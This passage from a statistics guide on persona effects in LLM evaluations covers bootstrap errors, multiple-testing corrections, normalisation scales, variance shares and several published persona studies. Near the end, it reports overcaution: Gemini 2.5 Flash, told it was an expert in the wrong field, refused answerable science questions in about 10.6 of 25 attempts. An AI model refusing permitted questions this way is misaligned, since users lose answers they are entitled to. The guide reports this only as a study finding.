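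Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications, one rating the safety of answers and one labelling political views. The corrected standard errors also allow for judges and temperatures the study didn't use, so part of the gap comes from making a broader claim.

### Calculating the errors

The clustered bootstrap is the easiest method to apply to a whole matrix:

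1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every answer to each drawn question together, across all the models, personas and runs.
3. Recalculate the rates, persona effects and interactions.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of each result is its standard error, and the middle 95% of its values form an interval.

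Drawing individual answers instead would give the mistaken 0.022 again. If the questions come in groups, such as several on one symptom, the team should draw whole groups. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, where the formulas give the same answer, but using it means the team doesn't have to derive a new formula for each comparison.

A mixed model estimates the fixed effects and the sampled variation together. In the notation of the statistics program R, the team's model would be

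```
advises_doctor ~ model * persona
    + (1 | question) + (1 | question:model)
    + (1 | question:persona) + (1 | question:model:persona)
```

The first line contains the fixed effects and their interaction. The brackets add the sources of variation between questions that correspond to Q, MQ, PQ and MPQ in the sum. Many analysts include only the first bracket, which assumes a persona has the same effect on every question. In the example, this assumption would reduce the standard error of the nurse effect from 0.028 to about 0.021.

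Mixed models handle missing answers well and give more precise estimates if their assumptions hold. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the publication behind the NIST summary, recommends a version for right-or-wrong answers. That version uses a different scale from percentage points, which can change the size of an interaction.

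It can also show whether to spend money on more questions or more runs. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On logical fallacies, accuracy varied less between questions, but the answers to each question were less consistent. An evaluator would gain more from extra questions on the first task and from extra runs on the second.

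### Testing many differences

The invented matrix has nine persona effects (three personas in three models). If none were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%. Testing all 66 pairs of rates would produce about three false alarms on average.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The team sorts the nine p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first one that is not below its threshold. Suppose the 10-point and 6-point nurse effects have the two smallest p-values, 0.0004 and 0.034. The first passes, but the second would have to be below 0.00625, so the 6-point effect, which looked significant on its own, is no longer significant after the correction.

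The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, which suits a search for effects to follow up. The team compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/9, finds the largest k that passes, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. If the other seven p-values are large, the 6-point effect fails here too, because its p-value is above its threshold of 0.011.

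Either correction works only if it covers every comparison the team looked at. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, enforces this by testing all pairs of models before it returns any results. A team that commits to a few comparisons in advance needs a milder correction. If it commits to only the three nurse effects, the strictest threshold is 0.05/3.

### Running a pilot

The ten-question pilot described earlier measured token counts with one run per cell. Estimating variances takes at least two runs, and more questions.

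1. **Choose the comparison and the smallest difference that matters.** Suppose the team wants to detect a nurse effect of 6 points in each model.

2. **Collect the pilot answers.** The team draws 30 questions at random from the same source as the full set and runs each one four times, with no persona and with the nurse, on all three models. That makes 720 answers and costs about $21 at the earlier invented prices, including three judges.

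3. **Estimate the rerun noise.** If a share p of the K answers in a cell advise seeing a doctor, the cell's variance is p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). The average over the 30 questions is W for that model and persona.

4. **Estimate how much the effect varies between questions.** For each question, the team subtracts the no-persona rate from the nurse rate and then takes the variance of the 30 differences. This still includes rerun noise, so the team subtracts W₁/K and W₂/K. If the variance is 0.09 and both values of W are 0.10, D is 0.09 − 0.025 − 0.025 = 0.04.

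5. **Allow for the pilot's own error.** A variance from 30 questions can easily be off by a quarter, so the 0.09 could really be 0.11. The team should plan for a D of 0.06.

6. **Choose the number of runs.** The cheapest number for a given precision is √((W₁ + W₂) × cost of a question / (D × cost of a run)), where the cost of a run covers one answer in every condition. If writing and checking a question costs $2 and one run in all 12 conditions costs $0.35, the result is about 4.4, so five runs is reasonable. With free questions from an existing dataset, one run of as many questions as possible would be best, plus a second run of some of them to keep track of rerun noise.

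7. **Calculate the number of questions.** With five runs, Miller's formula gives 7.85 × (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 0.06² = 218 questions. To keep 80% power at the strictest Holm threshold for three nurse effects, 7.85 becomes about 10.5 and the answer rises to 291. The team should do this for each model and use the largest result.

If 291 questions are too many, the team can drop a persona to reduce the number of runs, or keep 100 questions and accept that it will probably miss a 6-point effect. It can reuse the pilot answers in the full study if it used them only to estimate variances. If it chose the nurse comparison because the nurse effect looked large in the pilot, it should test that effect on new questions.

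## Putting models on a common scale

Which model a persona affects most depends on how the team measures change. A rise from 5% to 9% is smaller than a rise from 90% to 96% in percentage points, but larger as a ratio. Normalisation re-expresses results so that readers can compare models that differ in their usual rates, how far those rates can move, or how noisy they are.

### Three scales and three different winners

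In another invented example, the team compares the no-persona condition with the persona of a 75-year-old who lives alone, asking so many questions that sampling error hardly matters. p₀ is the share of answers without the persona that advise seeing a doctor, and p₁ is the share with it.

| | p₀ | p₁ | Percentage points: p₁ − p₀ | Log odds: ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) | Ratio: p₁/p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
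| Model A | 50% | 60% | **10** | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| Model B | 90% | 96% | 6 | **0.98** | 1.07 |
| Model C | 5% | 9% | 4 | 0.63 | **1.80** |

A difference in percentage points can be converted directly into a number of people. If 1,000 people aged 75 ask a question, the persona leads Model A to send 100 more of them to a doctor, Model B 60 more and Model C 40 more. A company choosing a model for the public needs this scale.

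The ratio is useful when a decision depends on growth from the present level. A clinic whose patients all come from Model C would need 80% more appointments for this group. But the ratio depends on which outcome the team counts. The share of answers that don't advise a doctor falls from 50 to 40% in Model A, from 10 to 4% in Model B and from 95 to 91% in Model C. This gives ratios of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.96, so Model B now changes most. The other two scales don't have this problem, because swapping the outcomes only reverses their signs.

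Log odds account for the limits at 0 and 100%. Model B could have risen by at most 10 points, and it rose by 6. Its odds, the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no", went from 9:1 to 24:1. This scale suits a researcher who assumes that the persona pushes on an underlying tendency, and that the same push moves a rate less when it is already near 0 or 100%. Three pairs of rates are not enough to test that assumption.

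Log odds are infinite at 0 and 100%. The usual fix is to add half an answer to each count, but this makes log odds very sensitive near those values. With 500 answers, going from no referrals to one changes the log odds by 1.1, which is more than Model B's whole persona effect.

An average rate can also understate a persona's effect. Suppose one model recommends seeing a doctor 10% of the time on half the questions and 90% on the rest, and another does so 50% of the time on every question. Both average 50%. If a persona adds 1.0 to the log odds on every question, the first model's average rises to about 60% and the second's to 73%. Calculated from these averages, the effect on the log odds is 0.39 for the first model and 1.0 for the second, although the persona added 1.0 for both. The mixed model described earlier avoids this by estimating the effect within questions.

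Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. A persona that multiplies the odds by 1.5 moves one model from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 93%. These effects differ by about 7 percentage points but are equal in log odds, so there is an interaction only on the first scale. If the persona raises one model's rate and lowers the other's, all three scales will show an interaction.

A team that tries every scale after seeing the results can therefore choose which model to call the most sensitive. Before the full run, it should write down the decision the comparison will inform and the scale that suits it. The invented team cares about what users receive, so it should use percentage points, perhaps with log odds as a planned check. If it publishes p₀ and p₁, readers can calculate the results on the other scales.

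### Problems that rescaling cannot repair

A team can't use a formula to work out answers it never collected. In an earlier example, the nurse persona lowered Model B's rate by 40 points at medium reasoning effort and by 20 at high effort. A team with only the medium-effort results couldn't have calculated the high-effort ones from them.

Missing results can also make a normalised score more misleading than a raw one. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which one model beats 90% of its competitors on two datasets and none on a third, while another beats 80% on all three. The first model averages 60%, but if its developer doesn't report the third dataset, its average rises to 90% and it moves ahead of the second.

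A judge's errors also affect the results of these formulas, and some scales magnify them. Suppose the judge finds every real referral by Model C but also reports one in 4% of the answers that contain none. Correcting for this changes Model C's rates from 5% and 9% to about 1% and 5.2%. The persona effect hardly changes in percentage points (4.2 instead of 4), but the ratio rises from 1.8 to 5. The team should fix the judge before calculating any ratio for a rare outcome.

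### Differences, ranges and standard deviations

Most other methods start from r(m, p), the rate for model m under persona p. Each one discards something.

| Method | Formula | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from control | r(m, p) − r(m, control) | The model's usual rate |
| Standardising within a model | (r(m, p) − average of m's rates) / standard deviation of m's rates | The usual rate and the size of the model's reactions |
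| Rank | 1 + number of models ahead + half the number tied | The size of every gap |
| Win rate | Average share of the other models that m beats, with a tie as half a win | The size of every gap |
| Bradley–Terry score θ | Chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)) | The size of each win, and any cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |
| Division by rerun noise | Difference from control / standard deviation between runs | How many users the change affects |

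Subtracting each model's no-persona control rate from its persona rates is the simplest and usually the best starting point. Its weakness is that every persona shares the same control. If rerun noise makes Model B's control rate 2 points too high, all three of its persona effects come out 2 points too low, and Model B seems to react the same way to any personal detail. Giving the control more runs than each persona reduces this risk.

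When outcomes use different units, the team can divide each difference by the length of its scale. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) had average scores on five-point scales but no variances, so it divided each difference from the baseline by 4, the distance from 1 to 5. This makes the units comparable but ignores how close each baseline is to the bottom of the scale. On one trait, GPT-4.1 had a baseline of 1.33 and DeepSeek-V3 had one of 2.78, so a persona could lower GPT-4.1's score by at most 0.08 of the scale's length, but DeepSeek-V3's by up to 0.45.

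A related method uses two reference scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines benchmarks with

z = (score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

so that the lower reference becomes 0 and the upper one 1. The developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models as work progressed, and they warn that totals are comparable only when the references are the same. With invented references of 20 and 70, a score of 60 becomes 0.80. If the upper reference rises to 90, the same score becomes 0.57.

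Standardising within a model also gives every model the same spread. Suppose Model A's rates in the four persona conditions are 70, 60, 80 and 70%, and Model C's are 60, 59, 61 and 60%. Both sets of rates become 0, −1.4, 1.4 and 0. This helps show whether two models react to the personas in the same pattern, but Model C's pattern may be just noise.

The team could instead divide each model's difference in means by the standard deviation of single answers in the control condition, which gives an effect size known as Glass's Δ. In the three-scale example, this is 0.20 for Model A, 0.20 for Model B and 0.18 for Model C, so the models are nearly tied even though each ranked first on one of the three scales.

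Real models differ in how they react to particular persona attributes, as well as in how strongly they react overall. Zhou and colleagues measured persona effects in log odds and found that training OLMo-3 on example answers strengthened the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of persona attribute and task, but weakened the effects of gender in all three tasks. A single multiplier therefore can't match the model's effects before training to its effects afterward.

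They also compared models' survey answers with those of real people. The version that reacted more strongly to personas sometimes fitted the human data worse, and rescaling its answers largely removed that disadvantage. But the errors remained where a model had put groups of people in the wrong order, because multiplying every effect by the same positive number can't change their order.

### Ranks, win rates and Bradley–Terry scores

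Ranks can combine many outcomes without a common unit, but a tiny difference can move a persona or model as many places as a large one.

In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested 41 personas on five small open models, in 48 settings that varied the persona's wording, the question format and the temperature. In Qwen2.5 7B, the standard deviation of accuracy across all personas and settings was under 1 percentage point, so a persona could fall many places in the ranking because its accuracy dropped by a fraction of a point. Their measure of how much a persona's rank changes therefore gives more weight to settings where the personas' accuracies are further apart.

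They also show how much an average can hide. Changing the setting moved Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by an average of 0.97 points, compared with 1.62 for the larger Qwen2.5 14B, so the smaller model looks steadier. But of the questions that Qwen2.5 7B got right in at least one setting, it got only 42% right in all 48, compared with 47% for the larger model. (The more settings there are, the harder it is to be right in all of them, so these two percentages mean little outside this study.)

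A win rate is a rank in another form. With M models,

win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

Because it depends on who else is in the comparison, a third model can change the order of the first two. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* has a small example with three tests:

| | Scores | Win rate, two models | Win rate, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10, 10, 10 | 33% | 67% |
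| Second model | 12, 12, 8 | 67% | 67% |
| Third model | 9, 9, 9 | – | 17% |

The second model beats the first on two tests out of three, but adding a weak third model to the comparison makes the first two tie. Adding another model like it would put the first model ahead.

Win rates can also favour a model that is usually a little better and occasionally much worse. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, reports both the win rate and a skill score, which measures how much a model reduces error relative to a simple baseline. AutoETS has a slightly higher win rate than LightGBM (33.0% against 31.8%) but a much lower skill score (−26.8% against 21.0%), a pattern that a few very large AutoETS errors would produce.

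Bradley–Terry scores come from many pairwise contests, and Elo ratings are the same thing on a different scale. A Bradley–Terry gap of 0 means an even contest, and a gap of 1 means the stronger model wins 73% of the time. Websites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, need a method like this because some pairs of models meet more often than others. The method adds little in a complete matrix, where every model does the same tasks. *fev-bench* proves that average ranks, win rates and Bradley–Terry scores all put the models in the same order in that case.

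The scores can be fragile when contests at the top are close. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the most influential ones. Reversing three votes was enough to change the top model. Removing one well-connected model, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, changed the rank of 28 others, one by ten places. These are worst cases, as random changes of the same size barely affected the order. The results are mainly a reason not to read much into first place without its confidence interval.

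Bradley–Terry scores fitted separately for each persona can't show whether a persona made a model's answers better or worse. The scores measure only differences between models, so the analyst has to fix one model's score, say Model A's, at zero. Suppose judges prefer Model B's answers to Model A's half the time with no persona and 60% of the time with the nurse persona. Model B's score rises from 0 to 0.41, but this could be because its answers improved or because Model A's got worse. To find out which, the team would need judges to compare the same model's answers with and without the persona.

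### Dividing by rerun noise

Some models change their answers a lot between identical runs. Dividing a persona effect by that variation shows how clearly the effect stands out from noise, but not how large it is. In an invented example, the nurse persona moves Model A's rate by 10 points and Model B's by 2. The standard deviation between complete runs of the questions is 5 points for Model A and 0.5 for Model B, so the ratios are 2 and 4. Model B has the higher ratio, even though its change affects a fifth as many users.

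The team also has to say which measure of noise it uses. If it divides by the standard error of an average instead of the standard deviation between single runs, extra runs will raise the ratio even though the model hasn't changed. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses a third measure, dividing the spread among models by the variation among the last few saved versions of one model during training.

The size of rerun noise depends on how it is measured. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer survey questions as various people, three times each. Reruns accounted for only 17.5% of the variance, but 29.5% of pairs of repeated answers differed. The study uses the 29.5% as a baseline when it hides part of the input and counts how many answers change. If 35% changed (an invented figure), that would be only 5.5 percentage points above the baseline.

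### An audit of brand recommendations

*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest example of a persona matrix with a rerun baseline. This May 2026 audit tested whether AI models recommend different brands to different buyers. All four authors work for Unusual, which two of them founded. The company helps brands change how AI models perceive them, according to Y Combinator's *Unusual*. The audit advises brands to write separate material for each type of buyer, which fits what the company sells.

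The audit used ten user personas, such as a London small-business owner and a German finance manager. Each message began "I'm a…" and continued with a request such as "best CRM software" (programs for keeping track of customers). The audit tested three configurations: GPT-5.4 mini at low and at high reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort. Both GPT configurations received eight prompts, but Claude received only four. Each configuration ran every pairing of persona and prompt ten times, for a total of 800 + 800 + 400 = 2,000 runs. Two judges read every answer, and a brand counted as recommended only if both agreed.

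The measure is the Jaccard similarity of two lists of brands:

J = brands on both lists / brands on either list

Two lists of five brands with three in common have a similarity of 3/7, or 0.43. To get a baseline for rerun noise, Jack and colleagues split each persona's ten runs into halves and compared the two resulting lists. They then compared the lists for different personas and subtracted the baseline rather than dividing by it.

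| Configuration | Same persona | Different personas | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | 0.467 | 0.346 | −0.12 | −0.153 to −0.091 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 0.505 | 0.343 | −0.16 | −0.194 to −0.139 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.424 | 0.222 | −0.20 | −0.263 to −0.156 |

Even lists for the same persona have a baseline similarity of only 0.42 to 0.51, so the personas account for only part of the dissimilarity in the third column. Dividing would have given the same order as subtracting, with the personas removing 26%, 32% and 48% of the baseline similarity.

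The baseline isn't a perfect match, though, because it compares lists built from five runs, while the comparison between personas uses lists built from all ten. More runs collect more of the brands that a model names only occasionally, which can raise or lower the similarity even if the persona has no effect. Building every list from five runs would remove this problem.

Claude has the largest shift, but that is weak evidence that it reacts more to personas than GPT does. Its interval overlaps the one for GPT at high effort. Overlap doesn't prove that two effects are equal, but Jack and colleagues say they can't distinguish these two. The gap between Claude's interval and the one for GPT at low effort is only 0.003.

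Claude's missing prompts are a bigger problem. If personas matter most on the four prompts it received, perhaps because the best product depends on the country, Claude will look more sensitive to personas than it is. Its interval doesn't account for this, because Jack and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling prompts, and four prompts can make only 35 different samples, none of which includes a missing prompt. The obvious remedy is to recalculate both GPT results on Claude's four prompts and compare the shifts prompt by prompt. Even then, the comparison would cover only one model from each company.

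The most striking figure the audit reports is that up to 75% of recommendations for mid-market brands swap when the persona changes, compared with 20 to 29% for category leaders. These figures are 1 − J between personas, without a rerun baseline, because the data for each tier were too thin to estimate one. For all brands together, 1 − J is already 0.50 to 0.58 when the persona stays the same. Some of the 75% is therefore rerun noise, but the audit's data don't show how much.

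A shift larger than rerun noise also doesn't show that the model responded to who the buyer was. The audit's companion paper, *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), reports an average similarity of 0.50 to 0.61 between single runs of an identical prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, such as replacing "best CRM" with "top CRM", reduced the similarity to 0.29, a larger drop than any persona shift in the audit.

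Rewording a request may well matter more than adding a sentence in front of it, because rewording can directly change what the model searches for. The audit did not include an irrelevant persona, such as a keen gardener, so it can't measure the effect of merely adding a sentence. It did vary the opening words for one persona, which changed the similarity between reruns by up to 0.04. This comparison shows how consistent the answers were under each wording, but not whether the different wordings led to the same brands.

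### Averaging the size of persona effects

To rank models by their overall sensitivity, the team can average the sizes of their persona effects and ignore the signs, as suggested earlier. The April 2026 study *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* defines sensitivity on a test as

Sens = average over personas of |accuracy with persona − baseline accuracy| / baseline accuracy

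Its ten personas are high and low versions of five personality traits. The experimenters produced them by adjusting the activity of selected neurons in open models, without using persona prompts.

Sens ignores the signs of the changes, so it shows that IFEval, a test of following instructions, and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, were both sensitive to steering, but not whether the personas helped. Averaged over four models, all ten personas raised accuracy on IFEval by 11 to 15 points, and all ten lowered it on BBH, in one case by 39.5 points.

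Dividing a change in score by the model's baseline inflates the result for weak models. On BBH, the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 11.70% without a persona and the largest 78.16%. A change of 3 points would become 0.26 for the small model and 0.04 for the large one.

The baseline also includes lucky guesses. On GPQA's four-option science questions, the smallest model scored 30.13%, and guessing would score 25%. If a persona reduced the model to guessing, the relative effect would be only 0.17, even though the model would have lost all its accuracy above chance.

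Finally, noise alone makes Sens positive, because taking absolute values stops the errors from cancelling. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average absolute effect is about 2.4 points even when no persona has any effect. Adding personas doesn't bring this average closer to zero. Dividing by the baseline turns those 2.4 points into 0.03 for a model that scores 80% and 0.20 for one that scores 12%.

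The study ran its models at temperature 0, which limits rerun noise but doesn't remove this floor. If a persona changes 45 of GPQA's 448 answers between right and wrong at random, the net change in score will have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

A better measure squares the persona effects, averages them and subtracts the average squared standard error. If the average square is 25 and the standard error is 3 points, the remainder is 25 − 9 = 16, and its square root gives a typical real effect of 4 points. When no persona has an effect, the remainder averages zero, so it will sometimes be negative. The team should report negative values as no detectable sensitivity. Printing the signed average beside this measure shows whether the personas mostly raise or lower the rate.

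## Measuring how much comes from the model and how much from the persona

A completed matrix can show whether the choice of model or the choice of persona affected the results more. Researchers usually compare the two by the share of variance each explains. Published shares for the persona range from under 2% to over 90%, mostly because the studies measured different things and chose different models and personas.

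### Dividing up the variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model recommends seeing a doctor 10 percentage points more often than the overall average and the other 10 points less often, while the averages for two personas are 2 points above and 2 points below it. The models contribute a variance of 10² = 100 and the personas 2² = 4, so the model accounts for 100/104 = 96% of the variance due to these two factors.

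Suppose the team instead picks two personas that are more extreme, 20 points either side of the average. Their variance is 400, so the persona's share is 400/500 = 80%. The model's share drops from 96% to 20%, although the models behave as before. Adding two personas that sit at the average would halve the personas' variance to 200 and cut their share to 67%.

Squaring also increases the ratio between the two effects. In the first case, the model effect is five times the persona effect in percentage points but 25 times in variance.

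If the persona's effect differs between models, the interaction takes a share too. For each pairing of model and persona, it is whatever the two averages fail to predict:

interaction = rate for the pairing − (model's average + persona's average − overall average)

In the earlier invented two-by-two table, Model A advised seeing a doctor in 80% of answers with no persona and 70% with the nurse, and Model B did so in 60% and 20%. The overall average is 57.5%, so the interaction for Model B with the nurse is 20 − (40 + 45 − 57.5) = −7.5 points. The interactions for the other three pairings are also 7.5 points, positive or negative. The three variances are 17.5² = 306 for the model, 12.5² = 156 for the persona and 7.5² = 56 for the interaction, or 59%, 30% and 11% of the total. The 11% share matters here because the nurse persona lowers the rate by 10 points for Model A and 40 points for Model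 B.

Those percentages divide the variance among four averages. Single answers, scored 1 or 0, vary much more because questions differ and reruns can give different results. With an overall rate of 57.5%, single answers have a variance of 0.244. The model accounts for 13% of it, the persona 6% and the interaction 2%. The other 79% comes from the questions, rerun noise and anything else the analysis leaves out. The model's share is correctly 59% of the first total and 13% of the second, so readers need to know which total a study is dividing to interpret the shares it reports.

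The persona can account for a large share of the variance in a model's answers even when that variance is small. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the persona accounted for 73% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's survey answers and 70% in Gemini's, compared with 19% for matched humans. The variance due to the persona was equal to 47% of the total variance in the human answers for GPT-5-mini and 62% for Gemini. GPT-5-mini has the higher share but the smaller amount because its answers vary less overall.

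### Four studies with different answers

In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase et al., 2026), seven models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. The persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the models' scores on an ADHD questionnaire, and the model explained 0.3%. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller et al., 2026), six models played five patients, and the result was nearly the reverse.

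*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) built social networks of AI agents and counted the comments each agent's posts attracted. When the number of models per network rose from two to four, the model's share rose and the persona's fell. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) studied how writing style affects decisions on consumer complaints and found almost no consistent persona effect.

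| Study | Outcome | Personas | Persona's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | ADHD questionnaire, filled in by the model | Three levels of ADHD, and none | 92.3% | 0.3% |
| | ADHD ratings by judges | The same | 89.5% | 2.6% |
| Haase and colleagues | Eating disorder questionnaire | Five patients | 14% | 49% |
| Roytburg and Ippolito, two models | Comments per post | 43 agent profiles | 8.6% | 10.2% |
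| Three models | | | 7.0% | 15.6% |
| Four models | | | 5.6% | 31.7% |
| Priest | Probability of a monetary remedy | 36 writing styles | 1.6% | 47% (the model that reworded the complaint) |

Much of the conflict comes from the different outcomes the studies measured. In the ADHD study, the persona prompt describes symptoms and the questionnaire then measures symptoms. Average scores rose from 1.2 out of 36 for the low persona to 29.0 for the high one, so the 92.3% persona share mainly confirms that the models can take on the assigned persona. In the network study, a social media profile doesn't specify how often other agents should reply to it, so there was little reason to expect a large persona share.

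The ADHD study uses a less direct outcome, ratings by three judge models that read what the persona said but not its instructions. When the persona gave a single account of a working day, the persona's share of those ratings was 89.5%. In 18-turn conversations it was 80.3%, partly because the high-ADHD persona faded as the conversation went on.

The shares of variance explained by the model and the prompt can depend on which outcome is scored. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each, and scored the same answers for originality and number of ideas. For originality, the prompt explained 36% of the variance and the model 41%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4%, the model 51% and rerun noise 34%. Only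 one of the ten prompts assigned a persona, so these aren't persona shares, but persona shares could easily vary by outcome too. In a health matrix, "I am a nurse" might account for most of the variation in technical vocabulary and very little of the variation in advice to see a doctor.

### The range of personas

The ADHD personas covered almost the whole scale. The eating disorder personas were all patients, whose published scores ran from 2.64 to 5.25 on a scale of 0 to 6, and the models' scores for them covered an even narrower range. Llama 3.3 70B, given full case descriptions, scored all five patients between 5.33 and 5.52. The 14% is low partly because the people chosen for the study were similar and partly because the models gave moderate and severe cases similar scores. The researchers also tested a healthy persona in four of the models, and its scores were close to the bottom of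 the scale. If they had counted it among the personas, the persona's share would have been far larger.

Models can also differ substantially on a particular persona when the model accounts for very little of the overall variance. In the ADHD study, the model accounted for 0.3% of the variance, which means that the models' overall averages typically differed from the general average by only about 0.6 points out of 36. But for the moderate persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 15.7 and GPT OSS 120B averaged 22.1. The statistical model had no term for an interaction between persona and model, so differences that appeared under one persona and not another were counted in the 6.8% labelled "residual". The paper concludes that persona expression generalises across models. I accept that for the order of the personas, which every model got right, but not for how strongly a given model plays each one.

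### Rotating models across personas

In an ordinary matrix, every model answers under every persona, so you can separate the persona's effect on popularity from the model's. In a social network, each agent keeps one persona and one model for the whole run. If one model happened to get the most entertaining personas, its success could be due to the model or to those personas.

Roytburg and Ippolito deal with this by rotating the models across personas. They split the personas into five equal groups, assign each group one of five open-weight models and run the network for 100 steps. Then they start again with the models reassigned, until each model has powered every group. The personas came from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and the models had 20 to 32 billion parameters.

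Rotation allows a direct comparison of the same persona under different models. With the other assignments in the same seed held fixed, a persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss-20b ran it and 8.9 when Magistral-Small did.

The rise in the model's share from 10.2% to 31.7% is harder to interpret. The percentages come from separate single-factor regressions, so they aren't parts of one total. The mix of models also changed between the two-model and four-model networks. Only four of the ten possible pairs of the five models include gpt-oss, which attracted by far the most comments. All the four-model networks in the calculation contained both gpt-oss and Magistral, the least popular model, and none contained Gemma. This widened the range of models, just as the ±20 personas widened the range of personas. Whether an agent ran on gpt-oss explained, by itself, 0.8% of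 the variance with two models and 28.8% with four.

An agent's comments also depend on its rivals. For two-model networks, a regression that included both the agent's own model and the other model explained 27.8%, close to the 31.7% for four-model networks, where the rivals were always the same.

However, the rise survived when the researchers standardised comments within each run and predicted held-out data. The model then explained 7%, 15% and 32%, while the persona explained 7%, 3% and −7%. (A negative value means that the predictions were worse than guessing the average.) gpt-oss also drew 48% more comments than random mixing would give with three models, and 93% more with four. So the model probably matters more than the persona in these larger networks, but the size of the increase depends on 24 four-model runs from two random seeds.

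The agents' personas were detectable in their text, but a persona can be detectable and still have little effect on the outcome. From a single post or comment, a simple classifier identified which of 43 personas the agent had 33% of the time, against 2% by chance. It identified which of five models the agent ran on 92% of the time. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) also found the model easier to identify than the persona, using lists of concepts drawn from models. Its classifier recognised the model in 88% of cases and, with the model held fixed, the persona in 32%, against 20% by chance.

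The model's effect on comments also came through the text of the posts. Once the analysis accounted for the style and length of an agent's posts, the model's name and the persona's name each explained at most 1 more percentage point of the variance.

### When the "model" is the one that wrote the prompt

Strictly speaking, Priest's 47% doesn't belong in the same column as the other figures. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that combined age, area, education and social class, with instructions to keep every fact. A single model, Jev, then gave a probability for each possible remedy. The 47% measures how much Jev's answer to a complaint depended on which model had reworded it. In the running example, this would be like having two models write the persona sentences.

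The analysis set aside the differences between complaints and divided what remained:

| Source of variation between versions of a complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects that appeared with both rewriting models | 1.6% |
| Which model did the rewriting | 47% |
| Effects specific to one complaint, persona and rewriting model | 39% |
| Order of the answer options, and rerun noise | 12% |

According to Priest, the 39% is mostly accidental wording, but it could include persona effects that only one rewriter's text brought out. One rewrite per style from each model isn't enough to separate the two. Some rewrites also changed the facts. Two auditing models looked for changes that could affect the remedy. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites it checked and the other flagged 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same ones.

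A small persona share didn't make the decisions stable. In the held-out test, every gap between groups in the rate of monetary remedies was under 0.5 points. But two versions of the same complaint written in different styles got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time, depending on the deciding system. An auditor looking for discrimination between groups would therefore find little, even though a complainant whose refund depended on wording would have a fair grievance.

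If one writer produces every persona in a matrix, you can't separate a persona's effect from the writer's habits, so it's better to have more than one person or model write each persona.

### Accuracy, where expert personas do little

Telling a model that it is an expert is common advice, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published prompts that do this. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton School, tested the advice on six OpenAI and Google models, using the GPQA-Diamond science questions and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Some prompts told the model it was a "world-class expert" in a subject, and others told it that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt.

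On the science questions, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline in any model. The only significant gain was 9.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the young child persona, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 16.4. One odd result among dozens of comparisons is weak evidence. The interval is wide despite the condition's 4,950 answers because they all come from the same 198 questions.

On the second set, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert persona. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved with five of them, gaining 8.9 points as an engineering expert. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not, so the persona effect on accuracy did not carry over even between versions from the same developer.

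Personas that implied ignorance often lowered accuracy. All three did so for o4-mini on the science questions, so a study that included the toddler persona would report a larger persona share than one that tested only experts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 attempts at each question, usually citing a lack of expertise.

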